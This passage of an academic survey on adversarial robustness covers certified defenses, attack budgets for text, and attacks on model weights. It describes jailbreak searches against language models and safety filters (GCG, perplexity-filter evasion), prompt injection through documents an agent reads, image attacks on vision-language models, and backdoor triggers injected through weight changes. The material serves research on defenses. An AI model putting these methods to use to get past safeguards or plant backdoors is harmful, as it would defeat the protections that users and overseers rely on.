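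In Melis and colleagues' comparison, SortNet has the highest certified accuracy at this budget, 40.39%, and its accuracy without an attack is 54.84%. Its design limits how quickly its output can change as its input changes. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes methods of this kind as the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The best adversarially trained networks keep about 75% accuracy under attack. For networks trained for certification, accuracy under attack is close to certified accuracy, so most of the gap between 40.39% and 75% probably comes from the accuracy that networks lose when they have to be easy to verify.

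Certified accuracy is much higher on easier data or with smaller budgets. The method of Melis and colleagues reached 65.08% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and 93.98% on MNIST at 0.3. Mądry and colleagues' well-known MNIST network, which was trained on PGD examples, had 88.0% accuracy under the best contest attack, so the certified network is more robust on MNIST.

### Networks with limited sensitivity

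Instead of analysing a finished network, a designer can build one whose output can't change quickly. A function F is L-Lipschitz if moving its input by some distance moves its output by at most L times as far:

$$\|F(x+\delta)-F(x)\|\le L\,\|\delta\|$$

Let M be the gap between the highest logit and the next highest. An attacker closes this gap with the smallest ℓ2 change to the logits by lowering one by M/2 and raising the other by M/2. Together, these changes have an ℓ2 length of M/√2. To move the logits that far, the attacker must move the input by at least

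$$R=\frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

so no smaller change can alter the prediction. If L is 1 and the gap is 1, the certified ℓ2 radius is 0.71. For a network that is L-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm, the same argument gives M/(2L). The certificate takes a single run of the network, because the logits already contain M.

Every network made of standard layers other than attention has a Lipschitz constant, but it is usually useless for certifying a radius. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) note in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* that finding its exact value is NP-hard even for two layers. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid upper limit, but it is usually far too high. If each of ten layers can double a distance, the limit is 1,024, and a gap of 1 certifies a radius of only 0.0007.

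Designers therefore give every layer a constant of 1, often by using orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without stretching it. Brau and colleagues describe several ways to keep the matrices orthogonal during training. Adding a penalty to the loss keeps them only approximately orthogonal, which loses the strict guarantee. They stay exactly orthogonal if each is computed from unrestricted parameters with a formula that always produces an orthogonal matrix. Khan and colleagues instead penalised violations at randomly sampled points near the training images. This made their networks harder to attack, but they call the result empirical because violations may remain between the samples.

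Training must also reward large gaps between logits, or the certificates will be valid but their radii will be close to zero. Transformers are harder to certify because attention multiplies the input by quantities that depend on the input, so its sensitivity has no upper limit. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

Most of these certificates use the ℓ2 norm, and the radii are small. *LipNeXt* (2026), which extends the approach to networks with billions of weights, reports certified accuracy at ℓ2 radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. The largest of these is 0.42, below the usual ℓ2 attack budget of 0.5. A network in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) has a certified accuracy of 70.6% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, but attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 reduced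 its accuracy to 21.0%. These results are consistent because changing every input value by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 1.74, about 12 times the certified radius.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can certify a classifier without any knowledge of its internal structure. The tester adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and takes the most common label as the prediction. This vote defines a new, smoothed classifier, and the certificate applies to that classifier rather than to the original.

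Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in each input value, and p the probability that a noisy copy of x gets label A. If an attacker moves the image by δ, the noisy copies move with it, and the share labelled A may fall. The tester knows p but not which noisy images get label A, so the proof has to allow for the worst arrangement. Moving the image changes the probability density of the noisy copy x + u by the factor

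$$\exp\left(\frac{2\,u\cdot\delta-\|\delta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

This factor depends only on how far u extends in the direction of δ. The attacker gains most if label A covers exactly the points where the factor is smallest, which are all the points on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.

Suppose this boundary lies at a distance t from x. If Φ(s) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below s, then p = Φ(t/σ). The attack brings the image closer to the boundary by ‖δ‖₂, so the probability of A falls to Φ((t − ‖δ‖₂)/σ). This stays above one half, and A keeps its majority, as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than t. The certified ℓ2 radius is therefore

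$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16. That is more than twice the usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10, but it doesn't cover the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values by ε produces an ℓ2 norm of about 55.4ε, so the certificate guarantees robustness only up to an ℓ∞ budget of 1.16/55.4, or about 5.3/255. To reach 8/255 with the same noise, p would have to be about 0.99975, which means the noise could change the label only about once in 4,000 tries, even though its standard deviation is half the full range of a colour value.

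The tester has to estimate p from a sample, so the guarantee is statistical. For CIFAR-10, *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses 100 noisy copies to choose the label and another 10,000 to estimate its probability, and allows a 0.1% chance of error. The sample size also limits the radius. If all 10,000 copies get the same label, the tester can conclude only that p is at least 0.9993, which gives a radius of 3.2σ. With σ = 0.5, the radius is 1.6, which is less than the 1.74 needed to cover an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. More copies would raise this limit, but the sample already takes thousands of times as much computation as a single prediction.

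### Certificates for changes to the weights

The same kind of proof can cover changes to a network's weights. In *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations*, Weng, Zhao and colleagues (2020) fix the input and let every weight in one layer change by at most ε. They look for the largest ε at which they can prove the prediction stays the same.

Because the earlier layers don't change, the values x_i entering the altered layer are known exactly. A change ν to one unit's weights shifts its sum by at most

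$$\left|\sum_i \nu_i x_i\right|\le\varepsilon\sum_i|x_i|$$

This is the formula for an ℓ∞ change to the input of a linear unit, with inputs and weights swapped. For example, if a unit has 1,000 inputs of 0.5 and every weight can change by 0.001, its sum can shift by up to 0.5. Weng and colleagues then carry linear bounds through the remaining layers, using the two lines around each ReLU. They find the largest provable ε by bisection, repeatedly halving the range that could contain it.

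Proving guarantees is harder when several layers change at once, because uncertain weights then multiply uncertain inputs. Weng and colleagues handle this case by adding interval bounds, which makes the results looser. NNV, a verifier that came fifth in the 2026 competition, now also covers weight changes.

They tested single-layer certificates on fully connected ten-layer networks. For comparison, they ran an attack that alters one layer so that chosen images get wrong labels while most other images keep theirs. The table gives the largest change to any single weight:

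| Altered layer | MNIST, certified | MNIST, attack | CIFAR-10, certified | CIFAR-10, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.000002 | 0.042 | 0.000004 | 0.036 |
| 8 | 0.000026 | 0.048 | 0.00005 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.0003 | 0.052 | 0.0007 | 0.056 |
| 10 | 0.0083 | 0.073 | 0.027 | 0.15 |

In the last layer, the attack needed changes about six to nine times the certified size. In layer 7, it needed changes about 9,000 times the certified size for CIFAR-10 and 21,000 times for MNIST. Weng and colleagues take this as a sign that earlier layers are more vulnerable. But between layers 10 and 7 of the MNIST network, the attack size fell by less than half, while the certified size fell by a factor of about 4,000. Most of the fall in certified size probably comes from bounds that get looser with every layer they pass through, which Weng and colleagues also mention. The attack doesn't determine the true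 limit either, since it had to preserve other predictions and may not have found the smallest harmful change.

Even a loose certificate can help an engineer compressing a network decide how much a layer's weights may change. Storing weights with fewer bits means rounding them, which changes their values. Weng and colleagues limited the rounding error in each layer to the median certified size for 100 training images. On photographs of house numbers, this improved the accuracy of a compressed eight-layer network by around 10%. In a six-layer network, limits based on the largest certified size gave 83% accuracy, while limits ten times as large gave 76.1%.

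## How is an attack budget set when the input is text?

An ℓ∞ budget suits images because a colour value can change slightly. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of 30,000 to 150,000 entries. Each token has a number, but the number is only a label, so tokens 500 and 501 may have nothing in common. The model looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers learned in training, and computes with that list.

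One can also write a token as a list with a 1 in that token's vocabulary position and 0 everywhere else. Replacing the token changes two entries of this list by 1. An ℓ∞ budget below 1 therefore allows no replacements, while a budget of 1 lets the attacker replace every token in the text.

A single replacement can also reverse a text's meaning. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a film review in which "good" becomes "bad", so a classifier should change its answer. *FreeLB* (2019) adds that a word's meaning depends on its context, so it is unclear how to construct replacements that preserve the label without having people check them.

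### Counting changes

The simplest budget for text, an ℓ0 budget, limits how many characters, words or tokens the attacker may replace. It models an attacker who needs a particular text to get past a classifier, such as a post that a moderation filter would block. A robustness claim under this budget covers every text that can be made from the original within the replacement limit, even if the changes alter its meaning.

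Ebrahimi and colleagues let an attacker change up to 10% of the characters in news articles. On average, changing 4.2% was enough to fool a classifier that sorted the articles by topic. When people sorted the articles, their median accuracy fell only from 87.5% on the originals to 85.7% on the altered versions. Replacing whole words was more likely to change the meaning, so the researchers required each new word to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech. Under these and a few other restrictions, changing one or two words fooled a sentiment classifier on only 2% of the sentences it had classified correctly.

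*InfoBERT* (2020) lets an attack move each word's embedding by at most ε, provided that a judge, such as a human reader, still gives the text its original label. This condition on meaning brings the definition closer to what people want from a robust model, but it makes the set of allowed changes depend on human judgement.

### Adding text

In tests of chat models, researchers often keep the original request and let the attacker append a fixed number of tokens of any kind. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, an attacker who can append 20 has 10^100 possible sequences to choose from. Few real attackers face a fixed token limit, so this budget mainly makes experiments comparable.

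A token budget has to specify where the tokens may go as well as how many there are, because a classifier that resists tokens in one position may not resist them in another. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained text classifiers to resist ten tokens added at the end of the text. The larger classifiers kept most of their resistance when the tokens came 90% of the way through, but no classifier reliably resisted tokens at the beginning.

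The budget can also be too large. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* that 20 added tokens can make a harmful request harmless. A safety detector may then be right to change its verdict, just as an image classifier may be right to change its label when ε is large.

The budgets for which they could prove robustness were much smaller. They used a version of randomized smoothing that replaces tokens at random instead of adding Gaussian noise. For a detector based on GPT-4o, the certificates covered an average of 2.02 replaced tokens anywhere in the request. For one based on Llama-3-8B, the average was 6.41 tokens when the attacker could change only the end of the request. *S-GBT* (2026) notes that an earlier method for certifying robustness to word replacements also becomes less effective as the number of allowed replacements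 grows.

Someone attacking a deployed system can usually write whatever they like. In prompt injection, for example, the attacker puts instructions into an email, web page or document that an AI agent will read. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) assume that this attacker can't see the agent's weights, and report success after a given number of attempts. With 800 attempts per task, the strongest attack they tried succeeded on 8.8% of tasks against their model and 78.8% against the best earlier defended model.

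The number of attempts measures search effort, so the 8.8% figure applies only to attackers who stop after 800 attempts and use methods no better than the one tested. A cap on queries can't hold attackers to 800 attempts if they can practise on their own copy of the system.

### How gradients guide a search over tokens

An attacker who has the weights can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each token's embedding. Following it in small steps, as in PGD, would lead to points between embeddings that don't correspond to any text. But the gradient can still rank the possible replacements. If token a is in position i, replacing it with token b changes the loss by approximately

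$$\left(E(b)-E(a)\right)\cdot\nabla_{E_i}L$$

where E(a) and E(b) are the two embeddings and the gradient is taken at position i. This is the same linear approximation as in FGSM. One forward and one backward pass give an estimate for every possible replacement, which means two million estimates for 20 positions and a vocabulary of 100,000.

A replacement changes the input a lot, so the gradient's estimate of its effect can be badly wrong. Suppose the attacker wants to raise the loss, and the gradient predicts a rise of 0.9 for one replacement and 0.6 for another. The real rises might be 0.1 and 0.5. The attacker therefore runs the model on a selection of promising candidates, keeps the best, and computes a new gradient. The best-known method of this kind for language models is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG).

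Ranking candidates by gradient doesn't always help. In one experiment, Chen, Wei and colleagues attacked a model protected by an input filter. Their attack succeeded on 88.0% of requests when it tested candidates without using gradients, and on 42.7% when it used gradients to choose them. The 42.7% is an average of three runs that ranged from 4% to 82%, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, a failed gradient attack on text is even weaker evidence of robustness than a failed PGD attack on images.

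### Changing embeddings and activations

Researchers can bring back a norm budget by letting the attacker change the embeddings directly. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, allow a separate change δ_i to the embedding of each token:

$$\|\delta_i\|_2\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every position }i$$

They set ε to between 5% and 10% of the average length of an embedding. PGD-style attacks work here because embeddings can change continuously.

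Only someone who runs the model can change its input embeddings. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) explains that online services usually accept only text, and that embedding changes don't transfer directly between models because each model has its own embeddings. A realistic attacker who changes embeddings therefore has full access to an open model, and could also fine-tune it. *Training with Honeypots* (Simko, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) treats attacks on embeddings as worst-case stress tests and attacks through text as realistic threats.

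Robustness to small embedding changes doesn't guarantee robustness to other texts. Suppose embeddings have an average length of 1 and the nearest other token is 0.8 away. An attack with a budget of 0.1 then can't reach another token, so the original is the only real text in the allowed region. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) found that after one-step attacks with ε = 0.1, the nearest token to each changed embedding was still the original one.

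Embedding attacks can also fail to produce a working text. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that harmful embeddings consistently stopped working when replaced with the nearest real tokens, because the replacement moved them too far.

Training on embedding changes can still help against text attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues found that it made models from five families more robust to three kinds of text attack, with 299 times less computation than an earlier method that trained on text attacks. They tested only 40 harmful requests, so small differences between methods mean little. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Its upper bound on a simplified transformer's error under text attacks falls as the radius of the embedding changes used in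 training grows.

Training on real text changes may still work better than training on embedding noise when there is enough computation to generate them. Attacks on Ebrahimi and colleagues' news classifier succeeded 98.2% of the time after ordinary training, 87.4% after training on embedding noise, and 69.3% after training on real character changes. For a large language model, the computation saved by working with embeddings may matter more than this difference.

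Researchers can also change activations, the numbers that a model's layers pass to one another. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) does this during training and tests the resulting models against attacks that the training did not include. As with embeddings, only someone who runs the model can make these changes, and there may be no input that would produce them. A claim that a model is robust to them covers a range of internal states rather than a set of texts.

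### Limiting how unusual the text may be

Token searches often produce gibberish, which a service can reject before it reaches the model. To represent an attacker who has to get past such a filter, a budget can limit how unusual the text is. This limit doesn't depend on the text's distance from an original, so the attacker can write a completely new request.

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, counted how often each token follows another in a trillion tokens of text. They then measured the perplexity of every stretch of eight tokens:

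$$\left(\prod_{n=2}^{8}\frac{1}{P(w_n\mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/7}$$

Here P(w_n | w_{n−1}) is the estimated probability that token w_n follows the one before it. A rare pair raises the perplexity, but more common pairs can offset it. If six pairs each have a probability of 1 in 100 and the seventh has a probability of 1 in a billion, the perplexity is 1,000. The researchers set the limit at 38,276, which lets 99.9% of ordinary text through.

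The paper's strongest attack tried random token replacements. Without the limit, it succeeded on an average of 89% of harmful requests across ten models. The filter blocked this version, but a version that considered only replacements the filter would accept still succeeded on 82%. A tester who hadn't adapted the attack would have greatly overestimated the protection. A stricter limit might stop more attacks, but it would also reject more ordinary text.

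Even a perfect result under this limit would cover only requests that pass the filter. Fluent text that persuades or deceives the model would pass easily, so a perfect result would have to cover those attacks too.

### Limiting computation

Attackers also have limited resources. In classical security, the effort needed to break a system is called its work factor. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models by counting the arithmetic operations in an attack. If one model is broken on the first attempt and another on the tenth, both have a 100% failure rate after ten attempts, although the second is much harder to break.

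They attacked a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights, using three methods:

| Attack | Success within ten steps | Trillions of operations to reach 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided token search (GCG) | 73% | 399.7 |
| Rewriting by another language model | 97% | 38.9 |
| Ready-made templates | 94% | 22.8 |

Each method had the same number of steps, but the token search needed about 17 times as much computation as the templates to reach 50% success. A budget measured in queries does not show this difference.

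Counting operations can also make a large model look more robust than it is. The token search needed 20 times as much computation against the 7-billion-weight model as against the one with 0.5 billion weights. But a model with 14 times as many weights takes roughly 14 times as much computation to run, which accounts for most of the increase. Howe and colleagues instead divide the computation used in an attack by the computation used in the model's original training. On this scale, attack success still rose smoothly as attackers used more computation, with no threshold below which a model was safe.

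A claim based on computation covers attackers who use up to a stated amount of it and whose algorithms are no better than those tested. Better algorithms can appear quickly and invalidate the claim, even if attackers have no more computing power than before. The AI-designed attacks in *Claudini* outperformed more than 30 earlier ones with the same number of operations and added tokens. Against an OpenAI safety filter, the best earlier algorithm succeeded on 47.5% of 40 harmful requests and the best new one on 80%.

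### Models that also take images

Many language models now accept images, so an ℓ∞ budget can again be used to limit changes to the pixels. An image encoder turns the pixels into vectors that the language model processes alongside its token embeddings. Every stage from the pixels to the answer can have a useful gradient, so an attacker can adjust the image in small steps. Someone who can only send inputs to a model can therefore influence its internal vectors continuously, although computing the best change still requires the weights or a similar model.

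Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, tested this on Qwen3-VL with 469 pairs of photographs. They altered one photograph in each pair to make the model report the contents of the other. A replacement was complete only if the model named the new object, confirmed that it was present, and denied that the original object was there:

| ε | Model confirms the new object | Complete replacement |
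|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 35.0% | 8.7% |
| 4/255 | 80.6% | 38.2% |
| 8/255 | 98.3% | 64.4% |

At 16/255, complete replacement reached 72%. An older kind of attack that pushes the model towards one fixed answer stayed at about 24% as the budget rose from 4/255 to 16/255, which suggests that the attack is weak. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models seemed robust to small changes because earlier methods were limited.

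They had full access to the model and didn't require the changes to survive compression or resizing, so an attack on a real service would probably need a larger ε. Even so, a robustness claim that covers only text doesn't rule out this kind of attack.

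## How much can a small change to the weights do?

An attacker who can alter a network's weights may need to change each one only slightly. In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) changed every weight of an ImageNet network by 0.001, choosing whether to raise or lower each one. The network's accuracy fell from 72.5% to 22.2%. When they chose the directions at random, accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points.

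### One change for all inputs

A norm-bounded weight attack limits the size of ν as an input attack limits the size of δ, but the attacker has to choose a single ν in advance for every image. The loss this attacker can cause is therefore never higher than it would be with a separate ν for each image:

$$\max_{\nu\in V}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(\theta+\nu,x_i,y_i)\;\le\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\nu\in V}L(\theta+\nu,x_i,y_i)$$

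Suppose that raising one weight by 0.1 increases the loss on one image by 0.3 and reduces it on another by 0.2, and that lowering it by the same amount does the reverse. An attacker who could change the weight separately for each image could add 0.25 to the average loss, but an attacker who must use the same change for both can add at most 0.05.

For a single image, this restriction disappears, and a weight change can imitate any input change. If a network's first layer multiplies the input by a matrix W, then

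$$(W+\nu)\,x=W(x+\delta)\qquad\text{when}\qquad \nu=\frac{W\delta\,x^{\top}}{\|x\|_2^2}$$

The size of this ν, relative to W, is at most ‖δ‖₂/‖x‖₂. For a gray CIFAR-10 image with every value at 0.5 and an input budget of 8/255, the ratio is at most about 6%. A 6% change to the first layer can therefore have the same effect on that image as any input attack within that budget. The same ν effectively adds a scaled copy of δ to every other image, but δ may be harmless there.

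### Estimating the damage

As with FGSM, a linear approximation gives the best change. Let g be the gradient of the average loss with respect to the weights. If no weight may change by more than ε, then

$$L(\theta+\nu)-L(\theta)\approx\sum_i\nu_i g_i\;\le\;\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|$$

and the attacker reaches the limit with ν = ε·sign(g). Suppose a network has 10 million weights, the gradient entries have an average size of 0.0001, and ε is 0.001. The loss then rises by 10,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.001, or 1.0. On an image whose correct label had a probability of 0.9, a rise of that size would reduce the probability to 0.33.

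Random signs would typically change the loss by only about 0.0003 if all the gradient entries had the same size. The chosen change is about 3,200 times as effective, compared with 55 times for a CIFAR-10 image. Networks have far more weights than inputs, so random noise in the weights underestimates what an attacker can do even more than random noise in the inputs does.

The attacker may also have to leave most of the weights alone. If only n of them may change, the best choice under the approximation is the n weights with the largest gradients. Sun and colleagues tested both kinds of budget on ResNet-34, which has more than 20 million weights:

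| Weights changed | Size of each change | Accuracy, random change | Accuracy, gradient-based change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| All | 0.0001 | 72.5% | 62.2% |
| All | 0.001 | 72.5% | 22.2% |
| All | 0.01 | 30.3% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 72.5% | 67.5% |
| 100 | 1 | 72.5% | 0.1% |

Guessing among ImageNet's thousand classes would give an accuracy of 0.1%. Changing 100 weights by 1 also reduced a German–English translation model's BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, from 35.33 to zero. But how well the attack works depends heavily on the network and the task. The same change had no measurable effect on a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10.

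A change of 1 is also large for a single weight. Weights typically start training at a size of about 0.03 in a layer where each unit has 2,304 inputs, as in part of ResNet-34. The attack on 100 weights therefore changes few weights, but it changes each one by a large amount.

The linear estimate ignores curvature, which matters more for weights than for inputs because training moves the weights towards a point where the gradient of the loss is close to zero. Near that point the estimate predicts almost no damage, although the loss may curve steeply upwards a short distance away. Sun and colleagues' guarantee for their one-step attack assumes that the loss is convex near the trained weights, and its error term grows with the curvature and with ε.

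An attacker can reduce the error by recomputing the gradient at each step. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Parameter Defense by Multi-Step Risk Minimization*, adapted PGD to do this. The attacker starts with no change and takes one step for each batch of training examples. If only n weights may change, the attacker returns to the allowed set by keeping the n largest changes and clipping them to ε.

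Sun and colleagues also attacked different parts of each network separately. Normalization layers, which rescale the signals passing between other layers, were the most sensitive part of both ResNet-34 and the translation model. This may be because each of their weights affects a whole channel of signals. Attention layers and word embeddings were less sensitive.

In ResNet-34, the early layers were more fragile than the later ones, as Weng and colleagues had suspected from their certificates. However, the comparison slightly favours the later layers, because the same 100 changed weights make up a much larger share of an early layer (about 37,000 weights) than of a late one (about 2.4 million).

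### Absolute and relative budgets

An absolute budget such as ε = 0.001 has no fixed meaning in a ReLU network, because the weights can be rescaled without changing the function. Multiplying one layer's weights and biases by a positive number c and dividing the next layer's weights by c leaves the output the same, since max(cz, 0) = c·max(z, 0).

The simplest case is a network with one input, one ReLU and two weights, which computes w₂·max(w₁x, 0). These three versions all output 1 when x = 1, and they agree on every other input too:

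| w₁ | w₂ | Lowest output if each weight may change by 0.05 | Lowest output if each weight may change by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.90 |

Under the absolute budget, the network can look robust or completely fragile depending on how its designer parameterized it. A designer could even improve the score without changing any predicted label, by multiplying the last layer by 10. This makes the gaps between logits ten times as large, but an absolute change of ε to that layer shifts the logits no further than before.

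The layer-relative budget, ‖ν_l‖ ≤ γ‖θ_l‖, removes both problems, but it still leaves the attacker a lot of freedom within a layer. A layer with a million weights of size 0.03 has an ℓ2 norm of 30. With γ = 0.005, the attacker may change every weight by 0.5% of its size, or change a single weight by 0.15, five times its size. A designer can also rescale a single unit, multiplying its incoming weights by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c, which changes each weight's share of the layer's norm.

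A stricter budget limits the change in each weight to a fraction of that weight's size, |ν_i| ≤ γ|θ_i|. Rescaling layers or units does not affect this budget. But a weight of zero can never change, so the budget excludes attacks that add a connection the network did not use.

### Hidden triggers

A weight attacker often wants the network to keep working normally, so that nobody notices the change. One such attack adds a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Garg, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, started from a trained network and looked for new weights θ′ within ε of the original weights θ that minimise

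$$L(\theta',\,x+T,\,t)+\lambda\,L(\theta',\,x,\,f_\theta(x))$$

The first term rewards the attacker's label t whenever the trigger T is present, and the second rewards agreement with the original network on normal inputs. The attack minimises the sum by gradient descent and clips every weight to within ε of its original value after each step, so it is PGD applied to the weights.

For CIFAR-10, the trigger was a black square of 5 × 5 pixels in the lower right corner, and the attacker's label was "dog". Garg and colleagues attacked networks of several depths:

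| ε | ResNet-20, normal accuracy | ResNet-20, trigger works | ResNet-56, normal accuracy | ResNet-56, trigger works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.5% | about 10% | 93.3% | about 10% |
| 0.002 | 86.8% | 18.1% | 89.3% | 75.4% |
| 0.005 | 87.3% | 90.6% | 92.0% | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 89.8% | 99.8% | 92.2% | 99.99% |
| No limit | 90.2% | 99.98% | 92.9% | 99.99% |

Normal accuracy fell most at the smallest budgets. The attacker then has to give up some of the original behaviour to make the trigger work, so an attack that is hard to detect by comparing weights may show up in an accuracy test. The deeper network was easier to attack at ε = 0.002, which fits the first-order formula, since that network has more weights to change.

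The attack also worked on text. With ε = 0.01, putting the word "trigger" at the start of a film review made one classifier label it positive 92.5% of the time. The attack lowered the classifier's normal accuracy from 80.0% to 75.8%.

Whether the changes are very small, as Garg and colleagues describe them, depends on the norm. For ResNet-56 at ε = 0.005, the largest change was 0.22% of the largest weight, but the sum of the absolute values of the changes was 7.5% of the same sum for the weights.

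Researchers use an ℓ∞ budget for two reasons: it represents a limit on the attacker, and it covers changes that could pass for rounding errors. An attacker might upload an altered copy of a public model, or send altered updates to a model that several parties train together. A small ε matters only in some of these cases. If users can compare a file with a trusted checksum, they will detect a change of any size. The budget is more realistic when the weights are expected to differ from the original, as they do after rounding or joint training.

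### Removing robustness while keeping accuracy

Another attack changes the weights without planting a trigger. Yu, Wang and Gao (2022), in *Adversarial Parameter Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, looked for weight changes that keep a network's normal accuracy but make it easy to fool with small input changes. Anyone who knows the weights have been changed this way can use ordinary adversarial examples.

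They used networks that had been through adversarial training and limited each weight's change to a fraction γ of its size. They computed the changes from 500 images and measured robust accuracy with PGD at an input budget of 8/255. These are the results for ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10:

| γ | Normal accuracy, random change | Robust accuracy, random change | Normal accuracy, attack | Robust accuracy, attack |
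|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.1% | 48.5% | 83% | 49% |
| 0.02 | 82.9% | 48.0% | 84% | 39% |
| 0.04 | 82.7% | 48.0% | 85% | 27% |
| 0.06 | 82.3% | 47.5% | 86% | 14% |
| 0.10 | 81.0% | 45.5% | 87% | 1% |

Normal accuracy rose by four points as robustness disappeared. Adversarial training usually lowers normal accuracy, so the attack may have partly undone that training. If so, weights that resist input attacks lie within 10% of weights that do not. Pan's study of one-step training also suggests this, since it found that a network could lose most of its robust accuracy along a path where the training loss barely changed.

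A user who tested only normal accuracy would have no reason to suspect the altered network, but running PGD would reveal the change immediately. In their 2023 version of the paper, Yu and colleagues report that the attack also greatly weakens networks trained with various other robust training methods.

Yu and colleagues' theory suggests how a change to the weights can reduce a network's accuracy under input attack without reducing its accuracy on real images. The signals that real images produce inside a network may fill only a small part of the available space. An attacker can change the weights only in directions outside that part, which leaves the outputs on real images exactly the same. But an input attacker can then push the signals into those directions.

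Suppose 1,000 of a linear unit's inputs are 0 in every real image. Giving each of them a weight of 0.01 doesn't affect the unit's score on any real image. But someone who can raise each of these inputs by 0.1 can now shift the score by 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 1.

Such changes can accumulate across layers. Yu and colleagues proved, under several conditions on the network and data, that some change to the weights of a sufficiently deep network preserves its accuracy while making a gradient-based measure of its robustness as small as the attacker likes. Their experiments partly support this. At γ = 0.04, robust accuracy fell from 45% to 30% for VGG19, another image network, and from 44% to 19% for a version with 32 extra layers. The deeper version also lost more normal accuracy, so the attack on it was less well hidden.

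The VGG19 results also show how much the attacker gains when a change has to serve fewer inputs. All three attacks below had γ = 0.02:

| Goal of the attack | Result |
|---|---|
| Lower robustness on all images | Robust accuracy fell from 45% to 38%, normal accuracy from 80% to 78% |
| Cause errors on one class | Accuracy on that class was 11%, and 77% on the others |
| Remove robustness on one chosen image | Succeeded for each of 100 images, all of which kept their correct labels |

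The last attack used a separate weight change for each of the 100 images. Yu and colleagues describe VGG19 as approximately safe against the first attack at this budget, but that conclusion does not apply to the other two attacks.

### Training networks to resist weight changes

Given the first-order formula, a direct defence is to make the gradient small. Sun and colleagues added a penalty on its size to the training loss, λΣ|g_i| for an ℓ∞ budget or λ‖g‖₂ for an ℓ2 budget. In some experiments, they instead trained on a mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss at the attacked weights.

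For ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, an attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.2 over all the weights reduced accuracy to 71.4% after ordinary training and 87.9% after training to resist such attacks. The resistance training also raised accuracy without an attack from 94.3% to 96.1%. An attack with a budget of 0.5 still reduced the resistant network's accuracy to 21.4%.

Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, use a bound on the damage in place of a simulated attack. Suppose the weights of one hidden layer may each change by ε, and let h be the list of values entering that layer. The gap between the logits of labels i and j can then shrink by at most

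$$\varepsilon\,\|h\|_1\;\Big(\prod_k R_k\Big)\;\|w_i-w_j\|_1$$

Here R_k is the largest sum of absolute weights going into any unit of a later hidden layer k, and w_i and w_j are the last-layer weights for the two labels. The weight change shifts each unit in the altered layer by at most ε‖h‖₁. Each later hidden layer can multiply the largest shift by up to R_k, and the last layer turns the result into a difference between logits.

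Let ε be 0.001 and ‖h‖₁ be 50, so that each unit shifts by at most 0.05. With one later hidden layer with R = 4 and a last-layer difference of norm 5, the gap shrinks by at most 0.05 × 4 × 5, or 1. With four such layers, the bound would be 64, which is probably far above the true effect. Like the weight certificates in the section on proofs, the bound becomes less useful with every layer.

When all the layers may change, the bound adds up a similar term for each one. Tsai and colleagues include the result in the training loss:

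$$L+\lambda\cdot(\text{largest possible loss of margin})+\mu\cdot(\text{size of the weights in each layer})$$

The last term comes from their analysis of generalization, which is how well a network's performance on training data carries over to new data. They showed that the gap between performance on training data and on new data can grow with the product of the layers' norms, so they penalise large norms.

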